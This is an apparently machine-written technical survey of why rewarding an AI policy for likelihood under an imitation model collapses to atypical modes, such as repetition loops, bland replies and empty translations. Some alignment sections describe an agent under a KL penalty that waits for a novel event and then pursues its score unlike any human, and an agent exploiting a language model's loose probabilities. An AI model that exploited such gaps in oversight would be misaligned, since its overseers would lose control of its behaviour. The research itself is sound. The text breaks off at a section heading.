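# Rewarding AI outputs for being likely under a model of human behaviour

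## What it means to reward an output for being likely

An imitation model is a statistical model that predicts what people do or write. The most familiar kind is a language model trained on human text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. Researchers have built similar models of images, video, game play and driving.

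Such a model assigns a probability to any output, including outputs that no person has ever produced, so it is tempting to use that probability as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, researchers call the system in training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs or actions. The policy writes a text or takes an action, the imitation model supplies the probability that a person would have done the same, and training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. Researchers hope the policy will learn to behave as a person might, without anyone having to write down what that involves.

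In its simplest form, rewarding outputs for being likely fails, and better engineering would not fix it. The single most probable output of a good model of human behaviour is often something people almost never produce, and the reward pushes the policy towards that output.

### From human examples to a reward

Write c for the context (a prompt, say, or a road scene) and x for the output. The imitation model is then p(x | c). Developers fit it by maximum likelihood: they collect contexts together with what people did in them, and adjust the model's parameters until the average of log p(x | c) over those examples is as high as they can make it. For an output made of parts, the log-likelihood splits into a sum:

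log p(x | c) = log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | c, x₁) + log p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) + …

Training a model of whole texts therefore comes down to training a predictor of the next token. Developers then freeze the model and apply it to the policy's outputs. The likelihood reward is r(x) = log p(x | c), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For text it can never rise above zero, since no probability exceeds one. (For continuous outputs, such as the angle of a robot's joint, p is a density, and its logarithm can be positive.)

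The sum above is the log-probability of the whole output. Each further token adds a term that is zero or negative, so the sum favours short outputs. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average that removes this bias, but a policy can raise its average by padding the output with easily predicted words. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers both the sum and the average for a different purpose, scoring a known correct answer after the policy has written out its reasoning.

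The bias towards short outputs can be severe. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to maximise the summed log-likelihood of its answers, as measured by the original model. By the end of training it solved 19.6% of 500 mathematics problems. When they computed the likelihood over a fixed number of tokens, so that stopping early brought no advantage, it solved 60.0%.

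One reason to reward an output for being likely is that the alternatives take a lot of work. Writing a reward function by hand is laborious and often leads to unwanted behaviour. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji et al., 2023) gives this as its reason for taking rewards from a model of unlabelled video instead. The usual substitute for a hand-written reward is to have human raters compare pairs of outputs. A likelihood reward needs no raters, only recordings of people doing the task.

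A model of human behaviour can also be used to score outputs for which no human comparison exists. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *mini-psych-agent*, put language-model agents through 25 interactive psychology experiments, in which an agent's early choices determine what it sees later. The agents soon reached histories that few or no human participants had reached. So the researchers trained a small neural network on human choices in each experiment, using tasks with data from more than 500 people, and scored the agents by the average log-likelihood of their choices under that network. The researchers acknowledge that these scores extrapolate, because they checked the networks against human histories and the agents' histories can be quite different.

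### Whose output, and whose probabilities

Log-likelihood enters the training of a policy in three ways that look alike on paper.

In ordinary imitation, which roboticists call behavioural cloning, people produce the outputs and the policy π assigns them probabilities. The trainer maximises the average of log π(x) over human examples, which is equivalent to minimising KL(human‖π), the KL divergence from people to policy. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the order of the two matters. In this order, the divergence rises sharply if the policy gives almost no probability to something people do, so the policy has to cover the whole range of human behaviour.

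The likelihood reward swaps both roles, so the policy produces the outputs and the frozen imitation model supplies the probabilities. Maximising the average of log p(x) over the policy's own outputs does not require the policy to cover any range of outputs.

Rewarding a policy for likely outputs, instead of cloning human behaviour, trains it on the situations it reaches by itself. A cloned policy learns only from situations that people got into, and its small errors compound once it acts alone. *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier proofs that the worst-case gap between expert and imitator grows with the square of the number of decisions.

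The remaining use is the KL penalty. Developers of chatbots commonly take some other reward, such as one learned from raters, and subtract a multiple of KL(π‖p) to hold the policy near the model it started from. Writing E for the average over the policy's outputs, and H(π) = −E[log π(x)] for the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π‖p) = −E[log p(x)] − H(π).

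A KL penalty is therefore a likelihood reward plus an entropy bonus, and the entropy bonus accounts for almost all of the difference between a usable objective and a useless one.

### What the best possible policy looks like

The expected reward, E[log p(x)], is an average weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest value. If the reward is the whole objective, the optimal policy therefore always produces the mode, the single most probable output (or any mixture of outputs that tie for most probable). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this argument about rewards of every kind, and adds that neither flawless exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent the collapse. The paper accepts that in translation or summarisation a user may only care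 about the one best output, but under a likelihood reward the "best" output is only the most probable one, which is a much weaker reason to prefer it.

Now add β times the entropy, so that the trainer maximises

J(π) = E[log p(x)] + β·H(π) = E[log p(x) − β·log π(x)].

Define a new distribution q(x) = p(x)^(1/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(x)^(1/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to one. Then log p(x) = β·log q(x) + β·log Z, and substituting this into J gives

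J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖q).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals q, so q is the unique optimum. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reaches the same result with the weight on log p instead of on the entropy.

When β is below one, the exponent 1/β is above one and the policy gives even more weight to outputs that are likely under the imitation model, while a β above one flattens the distribution. The policy matches the imitation model only at β = 1, where J equals −KL(π‖p), the identity from which both Kim and colleagues and Escontrela and colleagues start.

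If the reward is the per-token average, the exponent becomes 1/(β × length), so no single β recovers p when outputs vary in length. The exponent in p^(1/β) applies to the probability of a whole output. Lowering the temperature at each token, the usual way to make a chatbot less random, produces a different distribution, as Mittal and colleagues note.

Many trainers already have a KL penalty in place and might think of adding a likelihood reward on top. With weight α on the reward and β on the penalty, the objective is

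α·E[log p(x)] − β·KL(π‖p) = (α + β)·E[log p(x)] + β·H(π).

If the reward is α log p, where p is the human distribution, and a KL penalty of weight β keeps the policy close to p, the optimal policy is proportional to p^((α+β)/β). *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) has the case α = 1, where the exponent is 1 + 1/β. With the KL penalty alone, the optimal policy is p itself. Adding a likelihood reward with any positive α raises the exponent above one and so moves the policy away from the human distribution. A weak penalty lets it move a long way. For example, α = 1 and β = 0.1 give p to the eleventh power.

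This is one instance of a general formula. For any reward r, the optimum under a KL penalty is proportional to p(x)·exp(r(x)/β), known in physics as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts. The exponential turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case in which two outputs are equally probable under the starting model and differ by 0.1 in reward. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, the optimal policy produces the higher-reward output more than 10^43 times as often. The paper concludes that loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem the trainer set, rather than a fault in the optimiser. A likelihood reward is especially prone to this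 because the log-likelihoods of long texts can easily differ by tens of nats.

### A thousand flips of a weighted coin

Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the problem using 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The model in this example is exactly right, so the problem must come from rewarding likelihood itself.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. A run of 1,000 heads has log-likelihood 1,000 × ln 0.6, or −511 nats. A run with 600 heads and 400 tails has 600 × ln 0.6 + 400 × ln 0.4, or −673 nats. All heads is the mode, and it is more likely than any particular run with 600 heads by 162 nats, a factor of about 10^70. Yet its probability is only around 10^−222, so nobody will ever see it. Some run with exactly 600 heads is far more likely to occur, because there are more than 10^290 such runs and only one that is all heads.

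Real runs have 600 heads, give or take about 15, so their log-likelihoods cluster within a few nats of −673. Information theorists call this cluster the typical set, meaning the outputs whose log-likelihood is close to the average for samples from the model. Almost every sample falls in it. The all-heads run has the highest possible log-likelihood, −511, but that is about 26 standard deviations above the average, which is overwhelming evidence that the run did not come from the coin.

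Because the flips are independent, the optimal policy for each β samples each flip independently, with the probabilities of heads and tails in the ratio 0.6^(1/β) to 0.4^(1/β).

| Entropy weight β | Share of heads | Average log-likelihood under the true coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward alone) | 100% | −511 |
| 0.1 | 98% | −518 |
| 0.5 | 69% | −636 |
| 1 | 60% | −673 |
| 2 | 55% | −693 |

In the row for β = 0.5, the coin shows heads 69% of the time. Over ten flips, it would be hard to tell from the original. Over 1,000 flips, it averages 692 heads, about six standard deviations from the true coin's average. Small distortions in each part of a long output add up in the same way. Combining a likelihood reward of weight one with a KL penalty of weight one gives the same result as this row, since the exponent is again two.

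Cao and colleagues' data include a case very like the coin. In their N-back task, a participant watches a stream of items and reports whether each one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. An agent that always answers "non-match" performs at chance, yet it scores −0.249 nats per decision under the model of human choices, higher than the −0.458 that real people score. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to doing this when run without any memory of earlier items, answering "non-match" on 96.3% of trials and scoring −0.365. When it was given its full history, its balanced accuracy rose from 49.7% to 77.5%, but its likelihood score fell to −0.472.

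KL divergence corrects this because it penalizes missing entropy. The always-"non-match" policy has a divergence of 0.249 from the human model, compared with 0.042 to 0.197 for two other language models equipped with memory. Across the wider set of experiments, memory raised the agents' likelihood scores. For three of the four memory designs, Cao and colleagues attribute 76–95% of that gain to the agents' choices becoming more predictable. Only the small remainder reflected a closer match to people, although the likelihood scores alone would have suggested that nearly all of the gain did.

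### An atypical mode and a mistaken model

A likelihood reward can go wrong in two ways, and they call for different repairs.

The coin example shows that a perfect model's most probable output, its mode, can look nothing like its samples. In language, bad training examples can also cause this. The more good outputs a task has, the less probability each one gets, and the more easily a rare bad output becomes the mode. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) illustrates this with a simple calculation. Suppose there are 2^100 good abstracts for a scientific paper, all equally probable, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead, such as an empty page. A good abstract remains the mode only if that fraction is below 7.9 × 10^−30. If one example in a trillion is bad, a perfectly trained model's mode is a bad output, even though sampling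 from the model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion tries. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, almost one-third of the data could be bad before a bad output became the mode.

The other failure is model error, where the imitation model gives an output a probability different from the true probability that a person would produce it. Some error is inevitable. In particular, maximum likelihood training penalizes the model very little for giving some probability to things nobody does, because it scores the model only on what people did.

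Suppose instead that the data in the abstracts example are clean, but the fitted model wrongly gives a probability of 10^−20 to one string that no one would ever write. This raises the training loss by about 10^−20 nats per example, far too little for any training run to detect. But the string is now about 13 billion times as probable as any real abstract, so a policy trained on likelihood alone would write nothing else. Entropy prevents this only if β is large enough. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy writes the string about once in eight billion outputs, while at β = 0.25 it writes practically nothing else.

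An optimiser searching for the highest score will find the one string whose likelihood the model overestimates, even though random sampling would almost never produce it.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same asymmetry in terms of KL divergence. Suppose the trusted person never presses a button, but the imitation model p presses it with some tiny probability. KL(human‖p) is then tiny, so p is excellent by the standard of maximum likelihood. If a policy π is identical to p, KL(π‖p) is zero, so π is perfect by the standard of a KL penalty. But KL(π‖human) is infinite, because π sometimes does what the person never would. Good imitation guarantees a small KL(human‖p), and a KL penalty keeps KL(π‖p) small, but even together they don't bound KL(π‖human), which a safety argument would need to do.

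Model error and an atypical mode can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) discusses the strange modes of language models and points out that a bad output with a high score is evidence of model error only if the training distribution does not already imply it. The distinction matters because the two failures have different remedies. More data and a better model reduce model error but do nothing for an atypical mode. Entropy at β = 1 completely fixes an atypical mode, but the policy still copies all of the model's errors. The repetitive text that language models rate highly has a good deal to do with atypical modes, whereas the high ratings that image models give to unfamiliar pictures also raise the question of what a model has learned about inputs outside its data.

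### Maximising a score while staying close to a person

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, considered a relative of this idea early on. Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, began from the observation that imitation and maximisation both have flaws, and proposed a family of compromises between them. An agent chooses a distribution P over actions to maximise

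E[s(x)] − γ·D(P‖Q),

where s is a score for how well the action does the job, Q is a base distribution, γ sets how strongly the agent is held to Q, and D is a Rényi divergence. Rényi divergences are a family of distances between distributions, indexed by a number called the order. With ρ for the order, the definition is

D(P‖Q) = 1/(ρ − 1) · log E[(P(x)/Q(x))^(ρ−1)],

with the average taken over actions drawn from P. Following a suggestion that Taylor credits to someone called Patrick, Q could be an estimate of the actions a human would take. The agent would then pursue its score in a somewhat human-like way.

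The order ρ determines what "close" means. As ρ approaches 1, the divergence becomes the KL divergence, and the best P is proportional to Q(x)·exp(s(x)/γ), the general formula given earlier. For a single sampled action with γ = 1, the objective is s(x) + log Q(x) − log P(x), which combines a task score, a likelihood reward and an entropy bonus. As ρ goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x) over all actions, and the best P is what alignment researchers call a quantilizer, an agent that never makes any action much more probable than it is under the human estimate. A commenter on the post pointed out that order zero gives essentially a raw maximiser, which can put nearly all its probability on the top-scoring action as long as it keeps some on every other action that Q allows.

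Taylor raised the main objection in the same post. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI cannot solve them the way the person does. If the AI trains Q to imitate how the person fills in the grid, Q will usually fail because it cannot reproduce the person's reasoning. Under the infinite-order version, the AI may not make a correct grid much more likely than it is under Q, so it will rarely solve the puzzle unless γ is very low. Under any finite order, it may make a correct grid much more likely, but then there is little assurance that it is solving the puzzle in a human way.

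Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a starker version in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot can stack them too, but needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over just as the person does. Since the person never stacks slowly, a slow success has probability zero under a correct model of the person, and its log-likelihood is minus infinity. A failure has probability 0.05 and scores about −3 nats. A robot that minimises KL divergence from the human therefore knocks the pile over every time. This seems a serious objection to treating likelihood as a measure of what people would accept, because everyone involved wants the slow, successful stack.

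The repair Taylor pointed to changes the person's behaviour instead of the formula. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human demonstrator still completes the task, but in whatever way is hardest to tell from the AI's attempts. With the blocks, the demonstrator would stack them slowly. A trained judge tries to tell the two apart, and the AI learns by fooling it. The scheme can teach only behaviour that both the person and the AI can produce, so it can't teach movement if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl.

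The Sudoku and block-stacking problems are about ability, and they would arise even if Q described the person perfectly. Cohen and colleagues add a problem that comes from having to learn Q. They study an idealised imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the person, giving simpler ones more weight. One such hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until some new event and then single-mindedly pursues the score. Until the event happens, this hypothesis predicts the data exactly as well as the truth does, so past data can't count against it and the imitator must keep giving it some weight. An agent under a KL penalty can wait for the event and then act as the hypothesis predicts, adding only a little to the divergence, even if the real person would never behave that way. More training data helps only by making the simplest event that hasn't yet happened more complex, and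 that complexity grows extremely slowly.

The proof concerns an ideal that no one can build. As a practical check, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model tended not to give simple behaviours very low probability, and the agent exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over everything the person might do. In theory this solves the problem, but the exact version takes too much computation to run, and they had no approximation good enough to test.

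## Open-ended text: why the likeliest continuation repeats itself

A writing task is open-ended when many different continuations would be acceptable, as when a model continues a news report from its first sentence. Researchers have studied atypical modes more thoroughly in these tasks than anywhere else. In most experiments, they searched for a language model's mode, its most likely text, without training a policy. A policy trained on a likelihood reward alone would end up writing that text.

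### Searching GPT-2 for its most probable text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, a language model with 762 million parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The prompts were the opening paragraphs of web documents outside its training data, at most 40 tokens each.

Nobody can score every possible continuation, so researchers used approximate searches. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, say 16. At each step it extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary and keeps the 16 most probable results. Unlike greedy search, it can accept a less probable token now if that leads to a more probable text later.

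The alternative is to choose tokens at random. Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, first removes the unlikely tokens by keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, such as 0.95. It then rescales those probabilities to sum to one and samples from the set. The set might hold one token where the next word is obvious and hundreds where many words would fit.

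The researchers scored all the texts by perplexity under GPT-2 itself. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a perplexity of 12 corresponds to the same average uncertainty as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Text | Perplexity | Log-likelihood per token (nats) | Ends in a loop |
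|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | −2.52 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | −0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 texts | 1.48 | −0.39 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | −3.12 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, 0.95 | 13.13 | −2.57 | 0.36% |

A likelihood reward would rank the greedy texts far above the human ones, even though nearly three-quarters of the greedy texts are stuck repeating themselves. The gap is about 2.1 nats per token, or about 420 nats over a full passage.

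A better search probably wouldn't find better text, because the model already gives human text a much lower probability than the text beam search finds. A stronger search would move further away from human text. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts, it ended the text immediately on one of the paper's prompts. This preference for short outputs is better known from machine translation.

Beam search appears to loop less than greedy search, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute this largely to its shorter outputs. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, removed that difference by fixing every continuation at 100 tokens. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and counted repeated n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive tokens that had already occurred in the same continuation. Under greedy search, 43% of n-grams were repeats,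 compared with 0.5% in human text. On the test articles, 44% of four-token runs were repeats under greedy search and 52% under beam search.

The two sampling rows in the table distinguish the effect of an atypical mode from that of model error. If GPT-2 were a perfect model of web text, its own samples would have the same average log-likelihood as human text, but they average 0.6 nats per token lower. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that each have a tiny probability but together receive too much. Plain sampling eventually draws one of them, and the text drifts off topic. For example, a prompt about unicorns in the Andes produced an interview about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

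Plain sampling avoids the loops but keeps the model's errors. It is also the optimal policy for a likelihood reward with an entropy bonus of weight one. Nucleus sampling avoids the loops and removes most of the errors by excluding the least likely tokens at each step. It also scored highest on a measure that combines human judgements of how typical a text is with the model's probabilities, at 0.97 against 0.67 for plain sampling.

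### How a loop gets cheaper as it goes on

If a model has written "I love oranges." and then begins another sentence with "I love", the context already contains an example of what follows those words, so "oranges" becomes more probable. If the search picks it, the context contains two examples, and a third becomes more probable still.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence makes it more probable. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, and fed each one to a language model up to 100 times in a row. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than on their first appearance. The probabilities then rose almost steadily until they reached a ceiling. The random strings also showed the effect, but probabilities rose faster for sentences that were more probable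 to begin with, which are the kind that a search for probable text produces.

The model is also biased towards repetition before it has generated any text of its own. When Welleck and colleagues gave their model human-written text and had it predict only the next token, its top prediction had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time. The human writer's actual next token had appeared there 49% of the time.

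Once a loop is running, each further repetition barely lowers the text's log-likelihood. A hundred looped tokens at probability 0.95 each have a log-likelihood of 100 × ln 0.95, or about −5 nats. A hundred tokens of human prose at perplexity 12 have 100 × ln(1/12), or about −248 nats. The loop is more probable by a factor of roughly 10^105.

The first few copies in a loop are less predictable than the later ones. Suppose a ten-token sentence is as surprising as ordinary prose when it first appears (25 nats), and its tokens have probability 0.3 in the second copy, 0.7 in the third, 0.9 in the fourth and 0.95 from then on. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Xu and colleagues found. The second copy adds 12 nats, the third 3.6, the fourth about 1, and each later one about half a nat. Ten copies total about 45 nats, still far less than the 248 for human prose of the same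 length. Human prose keeps adding about 2.5 nats per token, so the loop always has a higher reward once the text is long enough. Averaging the reward per token doesn't help, because the loop's average rises towards −0.05 while that of human prose stays near −2.5.

Some of this feedback, in which repetition makes further repetition likelier, matches human text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in a pre-training corpus and found that the more often a word has appeared in a text, the likelier it is to appear again. People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row (Xu and colleagues give a rate of 0.02% for a large set of Wikipedia articles). But a text that has already repeated a sentence five times is clearly not ordinary prose, and a sixth copy may well be the best guess.

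Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, show that a model can learn to repeat itself from very few repetitive examples. They trained a small model on random walks through a graph, where each step went forward with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. They then replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that kept going back and forth between the first two points. With these examples in the data, the model's probability of going back rose towards one the longer a loop lasted, whereas it stayed roughly constant without them.

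A perfect predictor would do much the same. In a normal walk, one trip out and back has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while in a looping walk it is certain. Each trip therefore multiplies the odds of a looping walk by almost five. Five trips in a row raise the probability of a looping walk from one in a thousand to about 71%.

So the high probability of a loop's later tokens can be accurate even though loops are rare, because models seldom enter one by chance. Plain sampling from GPT-2 ended in a loop 0.22% of the time, compared with 0.28% for human text, so by this rough measure the model gives loops about the right total probability. But a single loop can be more likely than any one piece of good prose, just as 1,000 heads in a row is more likely than any one typical sequence of flips when a coin favours heads.

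### Why probable text is bland

Degenerate text can also be dull without repeating itself, for a different reason. Suppose a hundred people are asked what they did at the weekend. Five say "not much" and the other 95 each give a different, specific answer. "Not much" has probability 0.05 and every other answer has 0.01, so the most likely reply is the least informative one. A perfect model of these people would also give "not much" the highest probability.

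Model error can make this worse. Pipis and colleagues prove a result about a model that can't tell n kinds of context apart. In each kind, people give one particular response with probability 1 − p, and a generic response that fits everywhere with probability p. Such a model does best by giving the generic response probability p and each specific response (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.05, the generic response is the most likely once there are 20 kinds of context, even though 95% of people in each kind gave a specific response. Pipis and colleagues use this to explain why models that reason at length repeat familiar steps instead of attempting a hard one, but the same arithmetic applies to dull replies.

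Welleck and colleagues found signs of blandness even when the context was always human-written, which rules out a loop as the cause. Over a held-out set of articles, their model's top predictions for the next token included about 11,600 different tokens, compared with the 18,900 that the human writers used. The model picked common words too often at the expense of rare ones, and other researchers have linked a lack of rare words to text that readers find dull.

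Holtzman and colleagues suggest that predictability goes against the purpose of writing. They cite Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation imply that speakers avoid stating the obvious. The probability of successive tokens rises and falls in human text, dipping at the informative words, but stays high in beam-search text. They conjecture that this variation is an intrinsic property of human language, so larger models trained in the same way would be unlikely to solve the problem.

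### The training objective, the feedback or the data

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why loops get such high probability, and have tested each by changing the supposed cause and measuring the effect.

Welleck and colleagues blamed maximum likelihood training for this repetition. It rewards a model for giving probability to the correct next token, but puts little weight on which token ranks first or on the generated text as a whole. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty of −log(1 − p(c)) for each token c that they want to make less probable. One version penalises every token already in the context except the correct next one. In another, the model writes a continuation, and every token in it that belongs to a repeated n-gram is penalised.

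Using both versions cut the share of four-token runs that were repeats from 44.2% to 5.8% under greedy search, and from 52.3% to 1.3% under beam search, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity on real text rose only from 25.64 to 26.72. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's beam-search text to the original's in 82% of comparisons. They preferred it to nucleus-sampled text from the original model in 59%, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it to the nucleus-sampled text in 83%.

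Xu and colleagues found that the feedback persisted in models trained with unlikelihood, which weakens the case for blaming the objective. A repeated sentence in the input still made its next copy more probable. The version with the fewest repeats also tended to write text unrelated to the prompt. It scored 0.48 on MAUVE, which measures closeness to human text on a scale from 0 to 1, while the version that penalised only context tokens scored 0.57. Unlikelihood training removed the repeats it penalised but did not bring the text correspondingly close to what people write.

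Xu and colleagues instead trained a model to counter the feedback. They built training examples by repeating a sentence many times, and taught the model to halve a token's probability with each copy. This method, called DITTO, reversed the feedback. Under greedy search, repeated sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, the MAUVE score rose from 0.34 to 0.77, and the model became slightly better at predicting real text. But 22% of four-token runs were still repeats, against 1.1% in human text. Feedback therefore seems to explain why a model stays in a sentence-long loop better than it explains repetition in general.

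The remaining possible cause is the training data. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted each of five datasets into six parts by how repetitive the text was, and trained a separate model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, amplifying the repetition more than tenfold. The researchers then kept the ordinary likelihood objective but randomly hid repeated n-grams from the model during training. This reduced repeated runs of four tokens from 32.64% to 2.14%, while hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced them only to 22.66%.

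This result counts heavily against the view that the likelihood objective alone is enough to cause loops. The repair also raised perplexity on real text from 21.98 to 28.26. People repeat themselves for good reasons. Among 300 repeated word pairs that Li and colleagues examined, almost half served a grammatical purpose and about a quarter belonged to the topic of the text, and hiding earlier mentions made the topic words noticeably harder to predict. The repair is awkward for anyone who wants to use the model's probabilities as a reward, because it makes the model worse at predicting what people write.

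The three explanations are compatible. Repetition in the data teaches a model to copy, each repetition makes another more likely, and maximum likelihood training does little to discourage loops that the training data never contain. But whatever makes loops so probable, they became a problem mainly because the decoding method maximised probability. The biggest improvement in any of these experiments came from switching GPT-2 from greedy search to nucleus sampling, which cut its repetition rate from 73.66% to 0.36% without retraining.

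### Loops in recent models

Larger models and better training data have reduced repetition. Li and colleagues found that it fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then levelled off, and a 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Training Llama 2 on instructions and responses that contained little repetition cut its share of repeated word pairs from 48% to 15%, whereas training it on instruction data made from Wikipedia articles raised the share to 54%. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 leading chat models mostly didn't need special measures against repetition, even under greedy search.

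The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pipis and colleagues gave several of them problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy search, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30%, while the larger model that generated its training data looped in only 4%.

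That last comparison is good evidence of model error, because a perfect copy of the larger model would loop no more than the original. Sampling at a higher temperature largely stopped the loops, but the small models' answers were still longer than the larger model's, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. The effect of model size is less clear. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) also found that loops of whole statements occur mostly in reasoning models, but it found no significant link between looping and model size.

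Loops also turn up outside mathematics, and rates vary a good deal:

- *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8% of all generations, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models.
- Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, had models transcribe 496 pages of Brazilian Portuguese. Qwen3-VL-8B got stuck on 5.65% of them and DeepSeek-OCR on 21.98%. This is not an open-ended task at all, since each page has essentially one correct transcription.
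- *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes loops that stalled a commercial system for interpreting code, and traces them to greedy search and self-reinforcement.
- Ginart and colleagues document a single case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the leading commercial models, fell into a loop inside the programming tool Cursor.

The feedback also occurs in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into a conversation where it had not come up, and the more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. In loops that arose without such insertions, the repeated word had usually been getting more frequent before the loop began.

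A common defence is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. Ginart and colleagues found that, even with the best-performing setting of this penalty, two reasoning models still looped in up to about 4% of responses at low temperature. A stronger penalty harms good text, which has to reuse spaces, full stops and common words. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), which studies loops in models of up to 31 billion parameters, raising the penalty to 1.30 badly degraded one model's code, and 22 of 30 attempts at one task ran to the length limit with steadily worse syntax. Ginart and colleagues also tested a penalty adapted from file compression, which targets tokens that would extend a match with recent text. It reduced loops to effectively zero without lowering test scores.

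Some newer repairs try to prevent the loop from starting. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) studies models that developers have shrunk by removing parameters, and finds that a minimal change at the point where a loop begins can often disrupt it. Cardoso and colleagues trained models on pairs of better and worse outputs (preference training), with a looping transcription as the worse output wherever possible. One model looped on 2.62% of pages before training, 1.61% after ordinary likelihood training on correct transcriptions, and 0.20% after preference training as well. A general-purpose model of about the same size ended up looping more often than before training, with rates of 0.60%, 3.23% and 1.41% at the same stages.

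## Machine translation: when the likeliest output is empty

Loops make long texts too probable, but in machine translation the more common problem is that the most probable output is too short. For many source sentences, it is empty. This is surprising because a translation has to keep the meaning of its source, so it has far fewer acceptable outputs than a writing task.

A neural translation model produces one token at a time, like a language model, with the source sentence as context. It ends the translation with a stop token. If the stop token comes first, the translation is empty, and its log-likelihood is the log-probability of that one token.

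### Searching for the exact mode

Beam search can miss the mode, so Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search that is guaranteed to find it. The search starts from the log-likelihood of the translation that beam search found, then follows one partial translation as far as it can before trying another. Each added token lowers the log-likelihood, so once a partial translation scores below the best complete translation so far, none of its continuations can score higher than that translation, and the search skips them all. When no partial translations remain to explore, the best complete translation found must be the mode.

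They ran exact search on 2,169 English news sentences with a model that translates into German, and scored the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Greedy search scored 29.3, beam search of width 10 scored 30.3, and exact search scored 2.1. The most likely translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. Beam search never returned an empty translation, but it failed to find the most likely translation for 57.7% of the sentences. With a larger and better model, the most likely translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

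### Why stopping at once scores so well

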